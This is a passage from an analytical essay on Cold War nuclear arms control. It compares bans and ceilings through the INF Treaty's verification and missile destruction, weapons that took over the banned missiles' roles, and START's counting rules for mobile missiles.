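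This case fits poorly with the optimistic version of the arithmetic, in which each missile has an independent 5 per cent yearly chance of discovery. Under that assumption, the chance of all 72 missiles going unnoticed for two years would have been about 1 in 1,600. Under the pessimistic version, which treats each country's 24 missiles as a single hiding place, it would have been 74 per cent. Real missiles belong to units and share bases, so the pessimistic version is closer to the truth. American analysts may also have photographed some of these missiles and taken them for Soviet ones awaiting destruction.

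A change of government in East Germany finally exposed the missiles. Hyde thought that without the political opening in Eastern Europe the United States would have remained "totally in the dark".

Once the missiles were discovered, nobody disputed that they existed, and their exact number hardly mattered. The argument was then about whether they were illegal. Moscow replied that, before the signing, it had handed them over to three countries that were not parties to the treaty. Article I required each side to eliminate "its" missiles, and these arguably belonged to those countries. A photograph of an SS-23 in an East German garage could not show who owned it or when it had arrived. Hyde doubted that American intelligence could work out the date afterwards, since it had not been looking at the time.

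In September 1991 the US government concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith. It found a "probable" violation only in the Soviet failure to destroy, by the agreed procedure, the re-entry vehicles (the parts that carry a warhead down to its target) associated with these missiles.

American negotiators were partly responsible for the gap. Hafemeister, who had worked on the treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, cites the committee's explanation that the United States never asked about missiles shared with Soviet allies because it wanted to avoid discussing West Germany's Pershing IAs, whose use the two governments controlled jointly. Hyde found it galling that Moscow had protested about the Pershings while giving SS-23s to its own allies.

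The ban was still useful here because it meant that the mere existence of two dozen SS-23s in an allied army required an explanation. Under a ceiling, they would have looked like ordinary military equipment, and the argument would have been about whose total they belonged to. However, the ban did not compel anybody to get rid of them. Germany and the Czech Republic destroyed theirs, while Bulgaria and Slovakia each still had a few in 1997 and turned down American requests to scrap them, citing cost, the environment and their own security.

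Smaller incidents were easier to resolve. American officials learned that the Soviets had violated the treaty by briefly parking SS-20s and launchers just outside two sites where they were destroying missiles. The two sides redrew the site boundaries to include the parking places. A sighting under a ban gives the other side a strong case, but governments still have to decide whether the cause was cheating, carelessness or poorly drawn site boundaries.

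### Why a few weapons can matter more near zero

Christopher Ford, a former State Department official who worked on verification, thinks a hidden missile is worth far more to its owner under a ban than under a ceiling, whereas the comparison so far has assumed it is worth the same. In *Why Not Nuclear Disarmament?*, Ford (2010) starts with New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads. If Russia secretly deployed 1,566, it would exceed the ceiling by about 1 per cent, and American security would probably not suffer much. Sixteen hidden warheads would matter far more in a world where nobody else had any, and even one might if its owner could deliver it to another country's capital.

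Rhinelander's advice to tolerate small excesses under START rests on similar reasoning. One warhead over the 6,000 limit would have been trivial compared with the undercount that the treaty's own rules allowed. The CIA's *Soviet Forces and Capabilities for Strategic Nuclear Conflict Through the Late 1990s*, a national intelligence estimate of December 1988, calculated that a Soviet force of 6,000 "accountable" weapons would probably contain 8,000 real ones, mainly because of how the treaty would count bombers. In a crisis, the Soviets might be able to add a few thousand more by bringing mobile missiles out of storage and loading spare warheads. The State Department's intelligence chief dissented on this last point because he thought adding these weapons would be slow, disruptive and possibly visible.

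Small violations of a ceiling are tolerable only up to a point. When Baker defended START I in 1992, he added to Nitze's test that the United States should also be able to detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. A wide counting error makes this difficult because analysts cannot find a pattern in excesses they cannot detect individually.

Ford's comparison moves from a ceiling to a ban, but also from a world with thousands of nuclear weapons to a world with none. The second change explains most of the difference in what a hidden missile is worth. Under a ceiling of 20 warheads per side, 16 extra ones would nearly double a country's force. And if a ban covered only one type of missile, a cheater would still face all the other types. Ford himself writes that verification generally gets harder as arsenals get smaller, which applies to very low ceilings too.

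Countries that abolished their nuclear weapons would still know how to make them, so the economist Thomas Schelling expected them to keep plans for rebuilding quickly. In a serious crisis, he argued, each would fear that another had already started. The first to finish even a few weapons could threaten its rivals or bomb their nuclear plants before they caught up, so each would have a reason to start early. Two countries with 1,000 warheads each have much less reason to hurry, because neither gains much from building ten more.

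On this view, a disarmed world could be unstable even if every government were honest. Fetter describes how countries could react hastily to evidence of cheating that later proves wrong. He estimates that a state with a substantial nuclear industry could build weapons in less than a year, perhaps in a few months. A disarmament agreement would therefore need to give inspectors time to investigate before anyone responded, but a government that believed it was months behind a rival might not wait.

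The obvious reply to Schelling is that thousands of weapons on alert are dangerous too, through accidents and misjudgments as well as deliberate attack. His argument and Ford's show that the last few weapons are harder to give up than the thousands before them, but they don't show that zero is worse overall.

Fetter and Oelrich worry less than Ford about a very small cache. They put the threshold for a significant violation at several dozen to a hundred usable weapons. The right threshold probably depends on who is threatened. Ford suggests that the United States might accept some uncertainty about a few warheads, while a country as small as Israel might not.

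South Africa is the one case in which inspectors had to decide whether a country had really reached zero. It built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them in secret and disclosed the programme in 1993. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed without much trouble that it had dismantled the bombs it declared. It was harder to check that it had not made more uranium than it declared, and for this they relied largely on the enrichment plant's handwritten operating records. They judged the declaration accurate to within 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, the agency's standard allowance for one bomb. Fetter explains that this was accurate enough because South Africa had no nuclear-armed enemy to fear and little incentive to cheat. He estimates that a 5 per cent error in the American or Russian stocks of the 1990s would have amounted to material for about 5,000 bombs.

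### Nitze's answer for the INF missiles

Nitze answered that the Soviets could not keep a secret SS-20 force in working order without revealing it. Carlucci told Helms much the same, adding that a secret cache would quickly lose its military effectiveness. Weinberger, who opposed weak verification, told Helms he did not know whether the Soviets had the extra missiles, but that any they had would soon become unreliable.

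Other nuclear forces would also remain under a ban. Nitze pointed out that NATO would keep about 4,000 warheads in Europe after the INF missiles were gone, some on weapons that could reach deep into the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had about 10,000 intercontinental weapons, according to the December 1988 estimate. Fifty hidden SS-20s with three warheads each would have added 1.5 per cent to that total. Helms's highest figure, 300 missiles, would have added 9 per cent, which is harder to dismiss but would not have come close to giving Moscow a monopoly.

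The claim about decay is less certain than the claim about other forces. The Arms Control Association reported that Bulgarian and Slovak SS-23s were still "believed to be operational" in 1997, nearly a decade after the treaty had ended Soviet flight tests. Nobody had fired them to find out, and their owners did not need to hide them after 1990, so they were kept in easier conditions than a secret Soviet force would have been. Still, the claim that a hidden force would decay "quickly" was probably too strong.

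The SS-25 created another weakness because the Soviet Union could go on testing this lawful road-mobile missile, whose first stage was very similar to the SS-20's, and its crews could practise much of what an SS-20 crew needed to know. But they could not have test-flown a complete SS-20. A planner would therefore have had some doubt about whether the hidden missiles would work in a war, and they would have added little to a force that could already hit the same targets.

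### When a hidden weapon is worth having

Nitze's argument works best for weapons that need a visible organisation around them. A large mobile missile needs trucks, crews and exercises, and each gives the other side another chance to detect cheating. A cheater can lower that risk by putting everything in one depot, as the arithmetic suggests, but 50 missiles in one depot are hardly ready for use, and a single attack could destroy them. Spreading them out makes them more useful but also easier to find, especially under a ban, when there are no lawful missiles of the same type on the roads to hide them among.

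Nuclear warheads are much easier to hide than missiles. Fetter notes that several would fit in an ordinary garage and that a small team could look after them. Some designs need fresh tritium, a radioactive gas that decays over the years, but a state could take it from civilian stocks when it needed the weapons. An ordinary aircraft could then deliver them. A sighting would be just as damning under a ban on warheads as under a ban on missiles, but inspectors would be far less likely to make one. Hidden warheads would therefore keep more of their value than hidden missiles.

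The size of the remaining forces also matters. If both sides keep large arsenals, as they did under the INF Treaty, a ban on one type of weapon has most of the benefit of making violations clear and little of Ford's risk, because a small hidden cache changes nothing important. If the banned weapon is the only one that can decide a war, a clear violation may be discovered too late for its clarity to help. A ceiling in the thousands is then safer against small-scale cheating, though it leaves thousands of weapons in place. A ceiling of 10 or 20 has much the same problem as a ban.

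Fetter suggests making a ban on nuclear weapons less fragile by letting former nuclear powers keep a small stock of bomb components in separate, monitored stores. If one country removed its components, an alarm would alert the others, and they would remove theirs too. Cheating would then bring only a brief advantage, so governments would have less reason to hide a few bombs as insurance. The stores would need protection against a surprise attack, for example by being buried deeply or divided among several sites. But the arrangement depends on each country being able to rebuild about as fast as its rivals, and in Schelling's crisis countries would doubt that they could.

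## What the INF Treaty destroyed and what took over

Between the summer of 1988 and May 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty. Richter gives the totals by type, counting missiles both in storage and in service. Both sides met the treaty's deadlines, which ran from the day it took effect, 1 June 1988.

| Missile | Destroyed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
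| SS-20 | 654 | Three years |
| SS-4 | 149 | Three years |
| SS-5 | 6 | Three years |
| SSC-X-4 cruise missile, never deployed | 80 | Six months |
| SS-12 | 718 | 18 months |
| SS-23 | 239 | 18 months |
| **Soviet total** | **1,846** | |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 443 | Three years |
| Pershing II | 234 | Three years |
| Pershing IA | 169 | 18 months |
| **US total** | **846** | |

More than two-thirds of the 2,692 missiles destroyed under the treaty were Soviet. Of the total, 324 had little future anyway, because the Soviet Union had been replacing its SS-4s and SS-5s with the SS-20, and the American Pershing IAs were all in storage.

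### Burning, blasting and sawing

The treaty's elimination protocol set out how to destroy each part so that nobody could put a missile back together. The *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems*, in the Federation of American Scientists' text, required crews to burn or blow up solid-fuel stages and then crush any casing that survived. They had to cut a cruise missile's body in two lengthwise and sever its wings and tail at places other than the joints. American crews had to cut the Pershing II's launch truck in half. Soviet crews had to remove the launching gear from an SS-20's truck and saw the gear up, but they had to cut only 78 cm off the back of the chassis.

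In *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, Roland Lajoie, the general in charge of the new American inspection agency, described how the United States destroyed its missiles. The US Army bolted Pershing motors to a stand, fired them until the fuel was gone, crushed the casings and buried the remains. The Air Force drained its cruise missiles and sawed them in half, usually working round the clock over a weekend while Soviet inspectors watched.

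The Soviets blew up 582 of their SS-20s and launched the other 72 from two bases in Siberia, within the treaty's limit of 100 launches. All 72 flew on time, and a Soviet officer told Lajoie that launching was the "natural" death of a missile. The United States could have launched some of its own missiles but decided it would be too expensive and complicated.

A treaty that caps numbers can also require this kind of destruction. START I, whose text the Federation of American Scientists also hosts, set ceilings and required owners to burn or blow up the fuelled stages of the mobile missiles they eliminated.

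### The warheads survived

The INF Treaty banned missiles and their launchers but did not limit nuclear warheads. Before a missile reached the destruction site, its owner could remove and keep the nuclear device and guidance unit. Crews then crushed the empty front section.

The United States rebuilt the Pershing II's warhead as an aircraft bomb, the B61-10, according to Brookings' *Pershing II missile test launch*. The warhead soon returned to Europe in that form.

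The cruise missile's warhead, the W84, went into storage. Hans Kristensen, who tracks nuclear arsenals for the Federation of American Scientists, writes that factories finished making about 400 in 1988, when they were already redundant. The government formally retired them in 2006–07. About 380 were left when it began dismantling them, and officials still wanted to consider reusing the components. In October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. *Existing Nuke Warheads Might Fit Bill for New INF-Range Missile, Ex-Officials Say* (Leone, 2018) reported that within days former officials were suggesting the W84 for a new missile of INF range. The ban had made breakout take longer, because the United States would still have had to build the missile, but it had left the warhead available for 30 years.

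Frank von Hippel, a Princeton professor working with Soviet scientists on ways to verify warhead destruction, called the warheads' survival "a definite omission". The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit: Warheads to Survive Treaty's Ratification* quoted him on the day of the signing. But he also said that destroying warheads would make little sense while both countries could keep producing material for new ones, so he wanted to halt production as well. The Reagan administration refused, arguing that the Soviets could outproduce the United States and that its own planned weapons needed larger facilities.

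### What zero added to the ceiling

Under the Reykjavik ceiling, the Soviet Union could have kept 33 longer-range missiles and the United States 100. The two countries eventually destroyed 1,566 longer-range missiles between them, so the ceiling could have removed at most 1,433. The real number would have been lower, because both sides would have wanted spares and the United States wanted to convert some Pershing IIs.

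For shorter-range missiles, the American draft of March 1987 proposed an equal limit at the Soviet level, which would not have required either side to destroy any. Under the ban, the two sides destroyed 1,126.

| | Most the March 1987 ceilings could have removed | Destroyed under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Longer-range missiles | 1,433 | 1,566 |
| Shorter-range missiles | 0 | 1,126 |
| Total | 1,433 | 2,692 |

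Going to zero therefore added at least 1,259 missiles to the number destroyed, nearly nine-tenths of them shorter-range. How many more missiles a ban destroys than a ceiling depends on where the ceiling would have been set. The longer-range ceiling was already so low that going to zero added only about 9 per cent to the number destroyed, leaving out spares and conversions. The shorter-range ceiling would not have required any reduction.

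The treaty was a modest reduction when counted in warheads. The Los Angeles Times' *The Washington Summit: Intermediate-Range Missiles to Be Eliminated* put the total on both sides' missiles at 1,939. It listed 108 American Pershing IIs and 256 American cruise missiles, so the total apparently covers only missiles in service. Subtracting those 364 American warheads leaves 1,575 Soviet ones, which fits Shultz's statement to the Senate that the Soviets were giving up four times as many.

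The INF Treaty left far more weapons in place than it destroyed. Nitze said that NATO would keep about 4,000 warheads in Europe, and the CIA estimated that the Soviet Union had about 10,000 intercontinental weapons. The largest cut in Europe came without a treaty, when Washington and Moscow each announced in 1991 and 1992 that they would withdraw most of their short-range nuclear weapons. Richter estimates that the United States was left with 400 to 600 bombs in Europe, down from a Cold War peak of 7,400 weapons. If Nitze's figure was right, these unilateral steps removed roughly ten times as many American warheads from Europe as the INF Treaty did.

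### Who could still hit the SS-20's targets

Other weapons could fill many of the military roles of the missiles that the treaty destroyed. In November 1987, Stephen Sestanovich, a former Reagan administration expert on the Soviet Union, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Verification* that the Soviets could hit every SS-20 target with something else. Ralph Earle, the chief arms control negotiator under Carter, recalled that Moscow had aimed some of its SS-11 intercontinental missiles at Europe before it had the SS-20, and it could do so again.

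Nitze accepted that the treaty allowed this but told the Senate that using expensive long-range missiles on medium-range targets "generally is a waste of assets", as Belcher reported. How wasteful it was would have depended on how many long-range weapons Moscow could spare. Replacing all 1,575 warheads would have taken about 16 per cent of a force of 10,000, or 26 per cent of the 6,000 allowed under START's planned limit. Soviet planners would hardly have needed to replace every warhead, but the calculation shows how a cap on the substitute weapons makes banned ones harder to replace, and why Earle thought an INF agreement meant nothing without START.

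Intercontinental missiles were also a poor replacement for some of what the Soviets gave up. The Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval* reported Shultz's January 1988 testimony that the banned missiles could have attacked NATO's ports and airfields with conventional or chemical warheads as well as nuclear ones. Intercontinental missiles would have been a needlessly expensive way to attack a Belgian runway with conventional explosives.

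The clearest physical change was on the SS-20 bases. The treaty let either side convert a closed base for missiles outside the ban if it gave 30 days' notice. The Soviet Union turned a number of its bases over to the SS-25, another mobile nuclear missile, which the Votkinsk plant went on assembling. But an SS-25 had one warhead where an SS-20 had three, and the Soviet Union was already producing it when the treaty was signed. The whole SS-25 force would count as a substitute for the SS-20 only if Moscow built more SS-25s, or aimed more of them at Europe, because of the ban. The base conversions alone do not show that it did.

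### NATO's replacements

Western supporters of the treaty openly relied on other weapons. The National Institute for Public Policy quotes Lord Carrington, NATO's secretary general, listing the remaining nuclear systems in Europe among the things that tied the United States to its allies. In the January 1988 hearings, Carlucci said the treaty would not stop NATO from modernising its nuclear forces. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the military chiefs were reassured that NATO could go ahead with its plans, including new weapons with ranges under 300 miles (about 480 km). An incredulous Senator Edward Kennedy said "the ink is hardly dry" and the administration was already pressing for new deployments.

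One of these weapons was a replacement for Lance, a short-range nuclear missile. Papers of the National Security Council (1988) discuss making the replacement interchangeable with a German conventional missile of similar range, so that West Germany could keep a nuclear role without buying a separate system. The ban wasn't the reason for the programme, although a new missile with a range below 500 km looks like a substitute for the banned ones. Lance was ageing, and Crowe was describing plans that the treaty would let NATO continue. The ban probably did make the new missile more important to its supporters.

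The missile was also a politically awkward substitute. According to e-cultura's *Europa • Defesa*, an essay on NATO strategy, relying on short-range weapons alone could create the impression that a nuclear war might be confined to Europe, and opposition to them was growing in West Germany. In the withdrawals of 1991–92, the United States destroyed all its ground-launched missiles with ranges under 500 km. This category had seemed the most likely to grow after the INF Treaty, but it was gone from the American arsenal within about a year of the destruction of the last INF missile.

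Aircraft are the best-documented replacement on the NATO side, because the United States took the warhead from a banned missile, rebuilt it as a bomb and sent it back to Europe. The bomb only partly replaced the missile, since a Pershing II could reach its target within minutes, while a bomber or fighter has to fly there through air defences.

Cruise missiles on ships and aircraft are harder to assess. According to Russia Matters, a website on Russian policy, they can now carry nuclear warheads to much of the region the treaty was supposed to protect. The ban therefore left a large gap, but it may not have caused these missiles to spread, because navies and air forces had their own reasons to want them. The American ground-launched missile was adapted from the naval Tomahawk, so the naval version did not begin as a way around the treaty.

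| Weapon outside the ban | Evidence of substitution | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet SS-25 | It took over former SS-20 bases | The Soviets were already producing it |
| B61-10 bomb | It reused the Pershing II's warhead in Europe | It was slower and had to get past air defences |
| New NATO short-range missile | Officials promoted it during the INF hearings | Plans existed already, and the category was later abolished |
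| Air- and sea-launched cruise missiles | They cover many of the same targets | Both kinds had other uses and sponsors |

Allies could also have kept missiles of the banned class, because the treaty bound only the two superpowers. West Germany had 72 Pershing IAs. In August 1987 Chancellor Helmut Kohl promised to dismantle them without replacing them with more modern missiles, if the superpowers scrapped theirs. The SS-23s in Eastern Europe took much longer to eliminate. Slovakia destroyed its last ones in October 2000 and Bulgaria in October 2002, thirteen years after the Soviet Union had destroyed its own.

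### Several warheads on each missile

The 1972 Interim Agreement from SALT I is the standard example of displacement under a ceiling. It froze the number of missile launchers but didn't limit how many warheads each missile could carry. *Vladivostok and Beyond* (Firmage and Henry, 1975) reports that the United States could have 1,054 launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618, and that the two sides had another 656 and 740 on submarines, counting those under construction.

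This gave the Soviet Union 2,358 launchers and the United States 1,710, an imbalance that critics in Washington attacked. But the United States already had missiles with several independently aimed warheads and led by about two to one in deliverable warheads. The first reports of the Soviets deploying such missiles came in January 1975, so in 1972 their missile force had something like 2,400 independently aimed warheads. A two-to-one lead would put the American total near 5,000.

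By 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev were discussing cutting strategic warheads by about half, to 6,000 each, which implies that each side had roughly 12,000. The CIA put the Soviet total nearer 10,000. These later totals include weapons on bombers, so the comparison is rough, but the Soviet count had roughly quadrupled and the American count had probably doubled.

| Approximate totals | United States | Soviet Union |
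|---|---|---|
| Missile launchers, 1972 | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Strategic warheads, 1972 | 5,000 | 2,400 |
| Strategic warheads, late 1980s | 12,000 | 10,000–12,000 |

A tentative agreement at Vladivostok in 1974 would have allowed each side 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry multiple warheads. Firmage and Henry calculated that the Soviet Union could increase the warheads in its missile silos from 1,410 to 6,700 or more by 1985 without breaking the agreement.

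The ceiling does not explain all of this. The United States had begun putting several warheads on its missiles before SALT I, because one missile could then attack several targets, and the Interim Agreement, as Firmage and Henry note, did not constrain any American programme. The ceiling prevented countries from adding warheads by building more launchers, but it still allowed them to put more warheads on each missile. The same caution about causes applies to cruise missiles after INF.

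Missiles also got bigger. The Interim Agreement prohibited converting launchers for "light" missiles to hold "heavy" ones, but the two sides couldn't agree on what "heavy" meant. The United States told the Soviets it would treat any missile over 70 cubic metres as heavy, just above the SS-11's 69 cubic metres, but the Soviets had not accepted this limit. By 1975 they were replacing some SS-11s with the SS-19, which was about 50 per cent larger and could lift 7,500 pounds instead of 2,500. Some members of Congress called this a breach, but that was hard to prove without an agreed definition.

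### Across the boundary or inside the count

A ban leaves no lawful way to improve a banned weapon, so a state that wants to keep the capability has to use weapons outside the banned class. It can put the warhead on an aircraft, move the missile to sea or use a missile with a longer range. Each change requires a different carrier and often a different military service, and the replacement may do the job less well. Under a cap, a state can keep the weapon and make each counted unit more capable. SALT I counted launchers, so the United States and the Soviet Union added capability through warheads and lifting power.

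A ceiling also covers only certain weapons, and states can build others that it doesn't count. The SS-20 may be an example. SALT counted the SS-11s that Moscow had aimed at Europe, but not missiles with ranges below 5,500 km. A new medium-range missile could take over the European targets and free the SS-11s for use against the United States. The timing fits, although the Soviet Union also had a simpler motive, which was to replace its old SS-4s and SS-5s. If SALT did encourage the SS-20, the INF Treaty partly remedied a displacement that an earlier ceiling had caused.

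Some displacement is welcome. The Interim Agreement let each side replace old land-based launchers with new ones on submarines, up to 950 for the Soviet Union. Firmage and Henry wanted to go further by phasing out land-based intercontinental missiles and allowing more missile submarines. Their ban was meant to move weapons from silos, which the other side might destroy in a first strike, to submarines, which would be hard to find.

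### What drafters can do about it

Negotiators can widen the class of weapons a treaty bans, as they did when they added shorter-range missiles to the INF Treaty. According to the history in the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, Washington wanted limits on these missiles because they could cover the same targets as longer-range ones. Without such limits, the Soviets could have replaced some SS-20s with SS-12s. Widening the ban led to another round of argument within NATO and a dispute over West Germany's Pershings that nearly held up the treaty.

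In the first round of talks, the Soviet Union proposed limiting a still wider class, with a ceiling of 300 for each side on medium-range missiles and nuclear-capable aircraft combined. This would have limited the bombs that later took over part of the Pershing II's role. But the Soviets also wanted to count British and French forces on the Western side, and the United States insisted on a bilateral treaty. Aircraft carry conventional bombs too, so limiting them would have restricted forces NATO relied on for conventional defence. A wider class includes more weapons that somebody is unwilling to give up, so a ban becomes harder to agree on than a ceiling.

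Conversion bans are cheaper. The INF Treaty required crews to saw up cruise missile bodies, which prevented the United States from moving those missiles to ships but not from building new naval ones. The cost was mostly the value of the scrapped hardware, plus some inspection. Converted bases were more trouble to inspect. American inspectors had to keep visiting former SS-20 sites, and a 1989 agreement allowed them to use radiation detectors to tell whether a canister held a single-warhead SS-25 or an SS-20.

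Drafters can also write rules for whole types of equipment. Under the INF Treaty, if a launcher had ever contained or fired a banned missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for that missile. A state could still test a sea-launched missile on land, but only from a fixed test launcher that looked different from launchers for ground-launched missiles. Such rules stop a state from calling a banned weapon something else. They also cover equipment not meant as weapons, so they need exceptions, like the one that allowed each side 35 launchers for research rockets.

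The obvious way to fix a ceiling is to count what the last treaty left out. The Vladivostok agreement would have counted every missile of a type that either side had tested with multiple warheads against the limit of 1,320, however many warheads that missile carried. START I went further and assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, according to the text hosted by Equipo Nizkor, a human rights organisation. Putting more warheads on a missile could therefore use up more of the limit, but the official count could still fall well below the real one, especially for bombers.

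Whether a treaty bans weapons or caps them, limiting the warheads themselves would stop a state from moving them from one carrier to another. It would also be the most intrusive remedy. The secrecy of warhead designs on both sides hampered the work of von Hippel's group. To dispose of the plutonium, states could use it in reactors, but American administrations had prohibited that for fear of theft, and burying it or dumping it at sea would have raised environmental objections. The INF negotiators avoided these problems by requiring the missiles to be destroyed and letting each side take its warheads home.

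## Mobile missiles and sea-launched cruise missiles: bans proposed, ceilings agreed

The INF negotiators moved from a ceiling to a ban, but the START negotiators did the reverse. In 1985 the United States proposed banning mobile intercontinental missiles, which travel on trucks or trains instead of sitting in silos. START I, signed in July 1991, allowed each side up to 1,100 warheads on such missiles. The negotiators also argued for years about nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines before settling on a very loose ceiling outside the treaty. A few months later both governments withdrew those missiles from sea without negotiating.

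### Why Washington wanted mobile missiles banned

Satellites could count missile silos, which are large and fixed, but mobile missiles move around the countryside and are often out of sight. *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements* (Fetter and Garwin 1989) includes them among the new weapons that states would struggle to count from outside. Under a ban, states would not need to count them, because a single truck carrying an intercontinental missile would be a violation.

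Mobile launchers also made hidden spare missiles more useful, because a truck can collect a missile from a warehouse, while a silo is hard to dig in secret. *Mobile Missile Deal Is Shot Full of Holes*, a June 1989 opinion article in the Los Angeles Times, focused mainly on this risk. It said that the Soviets could bring stockpiled missiles into use quickly, with few visible preparations, and that there was "simply no way to verify such limitations".

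Some officials valued the proposed ban on mobile missiles at least as much for its use in bargaining. The Soviet Union was already deploying the SS-24 on trains and the SS-25 on trucks, while the United States had no mobile intercontinental missiles. In *Memorandum From the Chief Negotiator on Strategic Offensive Arms (Lehman)*, Lehman told Reagan that dropping the ban would give Moscow an unearned concession. He suggested continuing to propose it while asking the Soviets how they would address American concerns about verification and stability.

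In *Note From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*, Scowcroft gave President Bush similar advice in 1989. He wanted to keep the ban until Congress had acted on American mobile missiles and the verification problems were closer to being solved. In an attached memo, the defence secretary, Dick Cheney, warned that if Washington accepted mobile missiles too early, it would lose all its leverage over inspections and might end up with a treaty under which only the Soviets had a mobile force and nobody could verify the limits. Lehman and Cheney therefore saw proposing a ban partly as a way to get a better ceiling.

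The ban would also have been less clear-cut than the INF ban, because it prohibited a way of basing missiles but left the missiles lawful. The United States kept its ten-warhead MX missiles in silos, and the Air Force wanted additional ones on trains. The Soviets had SS-24s both in silos and on trains. Factories could have kept making both types, and lawfully made missiles could have armed a hidden train. In the April 1988 article *Without Mobility, START Won't Go*, Record asked how anyone would verify such a ban, and the administration's public case included no good answer.

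### Why it accepted them

Jeffrey Record, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, thought the test for mobile missiles should be whether they made nuclear war less likely, rather than verification. A mobile missile is harder to destroy in a surprise attack, so an attacker gains less by striking first, and the owner has less reason to fire early for fear of losing it.

Deep cuts made this argument stronger. Negotiators were reportedly considering a limit of 1,500 warheads on land-based intercontinental missiles. The United States had 1,000 such missiles, all in silos: 50 MXs, 450 Minuteman IIs with one warhead each and 500 Minuteman IIIs with three. The MXs alone would have used 500 of the 1,500 warheads. If Washington had filled the rest of its allowance with Minuteman IIIs, the Soviets would have had only about 383 silos to aim at, down from 1,000. Keeping every Minuteman II would have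 raised the number to about 683. Record wanted 250 to 500 Midgetmen, a planned mobile missile with a single warhead, so that the remaining warheads would be spread over more missiles and harder to find.

The Los Angeles Times article disputed whether American missiles would really be mobile. The Air Force planned to keep the MX trains on bases in peacetime, where they would be easier to destroy than missiles in silos. Sending the trains out during a crisis might look like preparation for an attack. The Soviets had far more empty land and already exercised their missiles there. This is a good argument against spending $25 billion on Midgetman and another $5 billion on the MX trains, but a weaker one for a ban, because a Soviet leader who expects his missiles to survive has less reason to fire them early, which benefits Americans.

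According to the same article, the administration dropped the ban as part of a bargain in which Congress was supposed to pay for both American missiles. In September 1989 Washington told Moscow that it would accept mobile missiles if Congress provided the money.

The next question was how many mobile warheads to allow. The Soviets had proposed a ceiling of 1,600. The options paper that Scowcroft sent to Bush listed several figures between 200 and 1,000, depending on whether the treaty would allow mobile missiles with several warheads. A ceiling of 500 would have allowed only the 50 MXs planned for trains, so 800 was the lowest ceiling that could also accommodate Midgetman. According to the paper, once each side had several hundred launchers, verification and breakout were no longer the main reasons for choosing one number over another. American procurement plans influenced the ceiling more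 than any estimate of what inspectors could count.

In September 1991, two months after signing START I, Bush cancelled the MX trains and the mobile version of Midgetman. The United States never deployed a mobile missile under its allowance of 1,100 warheads, so its own decision left only the Soviet Union with a mobile force, as Cheney had feared.

### How START made the number checkable

Mobile missiles survive because the enemy cannot find them, but the enemy must be able to count them to verify a ceiling. START required the missiles to stay in known places most of the time and allowed them to scatter in a crisis.

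The American position in 1989 confined road-mobile missiles to "restricted areas" of 25 square kilometres, with exceptions for exercises and emergencies. Such a rule can make missiles easier to count but also easier to hit. Officials in Washington disagreed about how much time the missiles could spend outside these areas. Intelligence officials thought monitoring would improve if no more than 10 per cent of the missiles were outside at once, but one plan for basing Midgetman in the American Southwest might have needed up to 30 per cent outside. The Pentagon preferred larger areas with free movement inside them.

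The treaty's final text limited each restricted area for road-mobile missiles to five square kilometres and ten launchers. Garages there could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared at the site. Missile trains had to be based at declared garrisons. At the other side's request, the owner had to open garage roofs and display launchers to satellites, much as the Soviets did with the SS-25 under the INF Treaty.

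Launchers could leave their base for training, maintenance or a move to another base. The owner had to give notice of transfers and large exercises, and after an exercise inspectors could check that the base had no more missiles than declared. In an emergency a country could disperse its whole force and report this afterwards. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the general method, in which the two sides exchanged data and notifications and inspectors visited to confirm them.

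START assigned one warhead to each SS-25 and ten to each SS-24, so 1,100 warheads could mean 1,100 SS-25s or 110 SS-24s. Inspectors could look under the nose cones of a few missiles, up to ten times a year, to check that they carried no more warheads than the assigned number.

The two sides counted new mobile missiles at the factory. START gave each the right to portal monitoring at plants where the other assembled them. American inspectors could stay at Votkinsk, where they were already watching for SS-20s, and set up another post at Pavlograd in Ukraine. The Soviets could monitor a plant in Utah that made first stages for the MX.

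Each mobile missile also had a "unique identifier", which was a production number that its owner applied with its own technology. The owner reported these numbers, and inspectors could read them on the missiles they found. The whole system worked like a ledger:

missiles now = missiles declared at the start + missiles leaving the factories − missiles destroyed or launched

If 20 new missiles left Votkinsk and the owner destroyed five old ones, the total should rise by 15, and inspectors should not find any missile whose number was missing from the list. The ledger also included missiles in storage, and the treaty limited each side to 250 spare missiles of mobile types. Silo-based missiles had no such limit. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, pointed out that a state could lawfully keep producing and storing them, and might later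 use them for breakout.

The missile records could miss any missiles that were already hidden when the treaty began, because those would never have gone past an inspector. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Capability of the United States to Monitor Compliance With the START Treaty* (1992) reported that American agencies believed they could adequately count deployed mobile missiles, but it called their ability to count the spares "questionable". The director of central intelligence could "neither confirm nor refute" the Soviet figures for missiles in storage, though he judged that the Soviets had not hidden several hundred or more.

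The United States had tried to narrow this gap by demanding portal monitoring at the plants that made large solid-fuel rocket motors, since even a hidden assembly shop would have needed motors. The Soviets resisted, and the Americans dropped the demand in return for Soviet concessions on the American B-1 and B-2 bombers. The chief US negotiator admitted that this left less confidence that nobody was making or storing extra missiles at undeclared sites.

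The claim that limits on mobile missiles could not be verified was wrong about the deployed force but at least partly right about the spares. A ban would not have made a hidden SS-25 easier to find, but it would have closed the training bases and the assembly lines that made only mobile missiles, leaving fewer facilities to support a secret force.

The committee was also relaxed about the limits of American monitoring because the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and its missile industry was now split between countries. It wrote that those limits would have worried it much more if the Soviet Union had still been united and hostile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the military significance of plausible cheating would be minimal but declined to say how many hidden missiles would be significant. The senators would have preferred a specific number, ideally set before anyone had estimated how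 much cheating was feasible.

### A ceiling as a ban on untagged missiles

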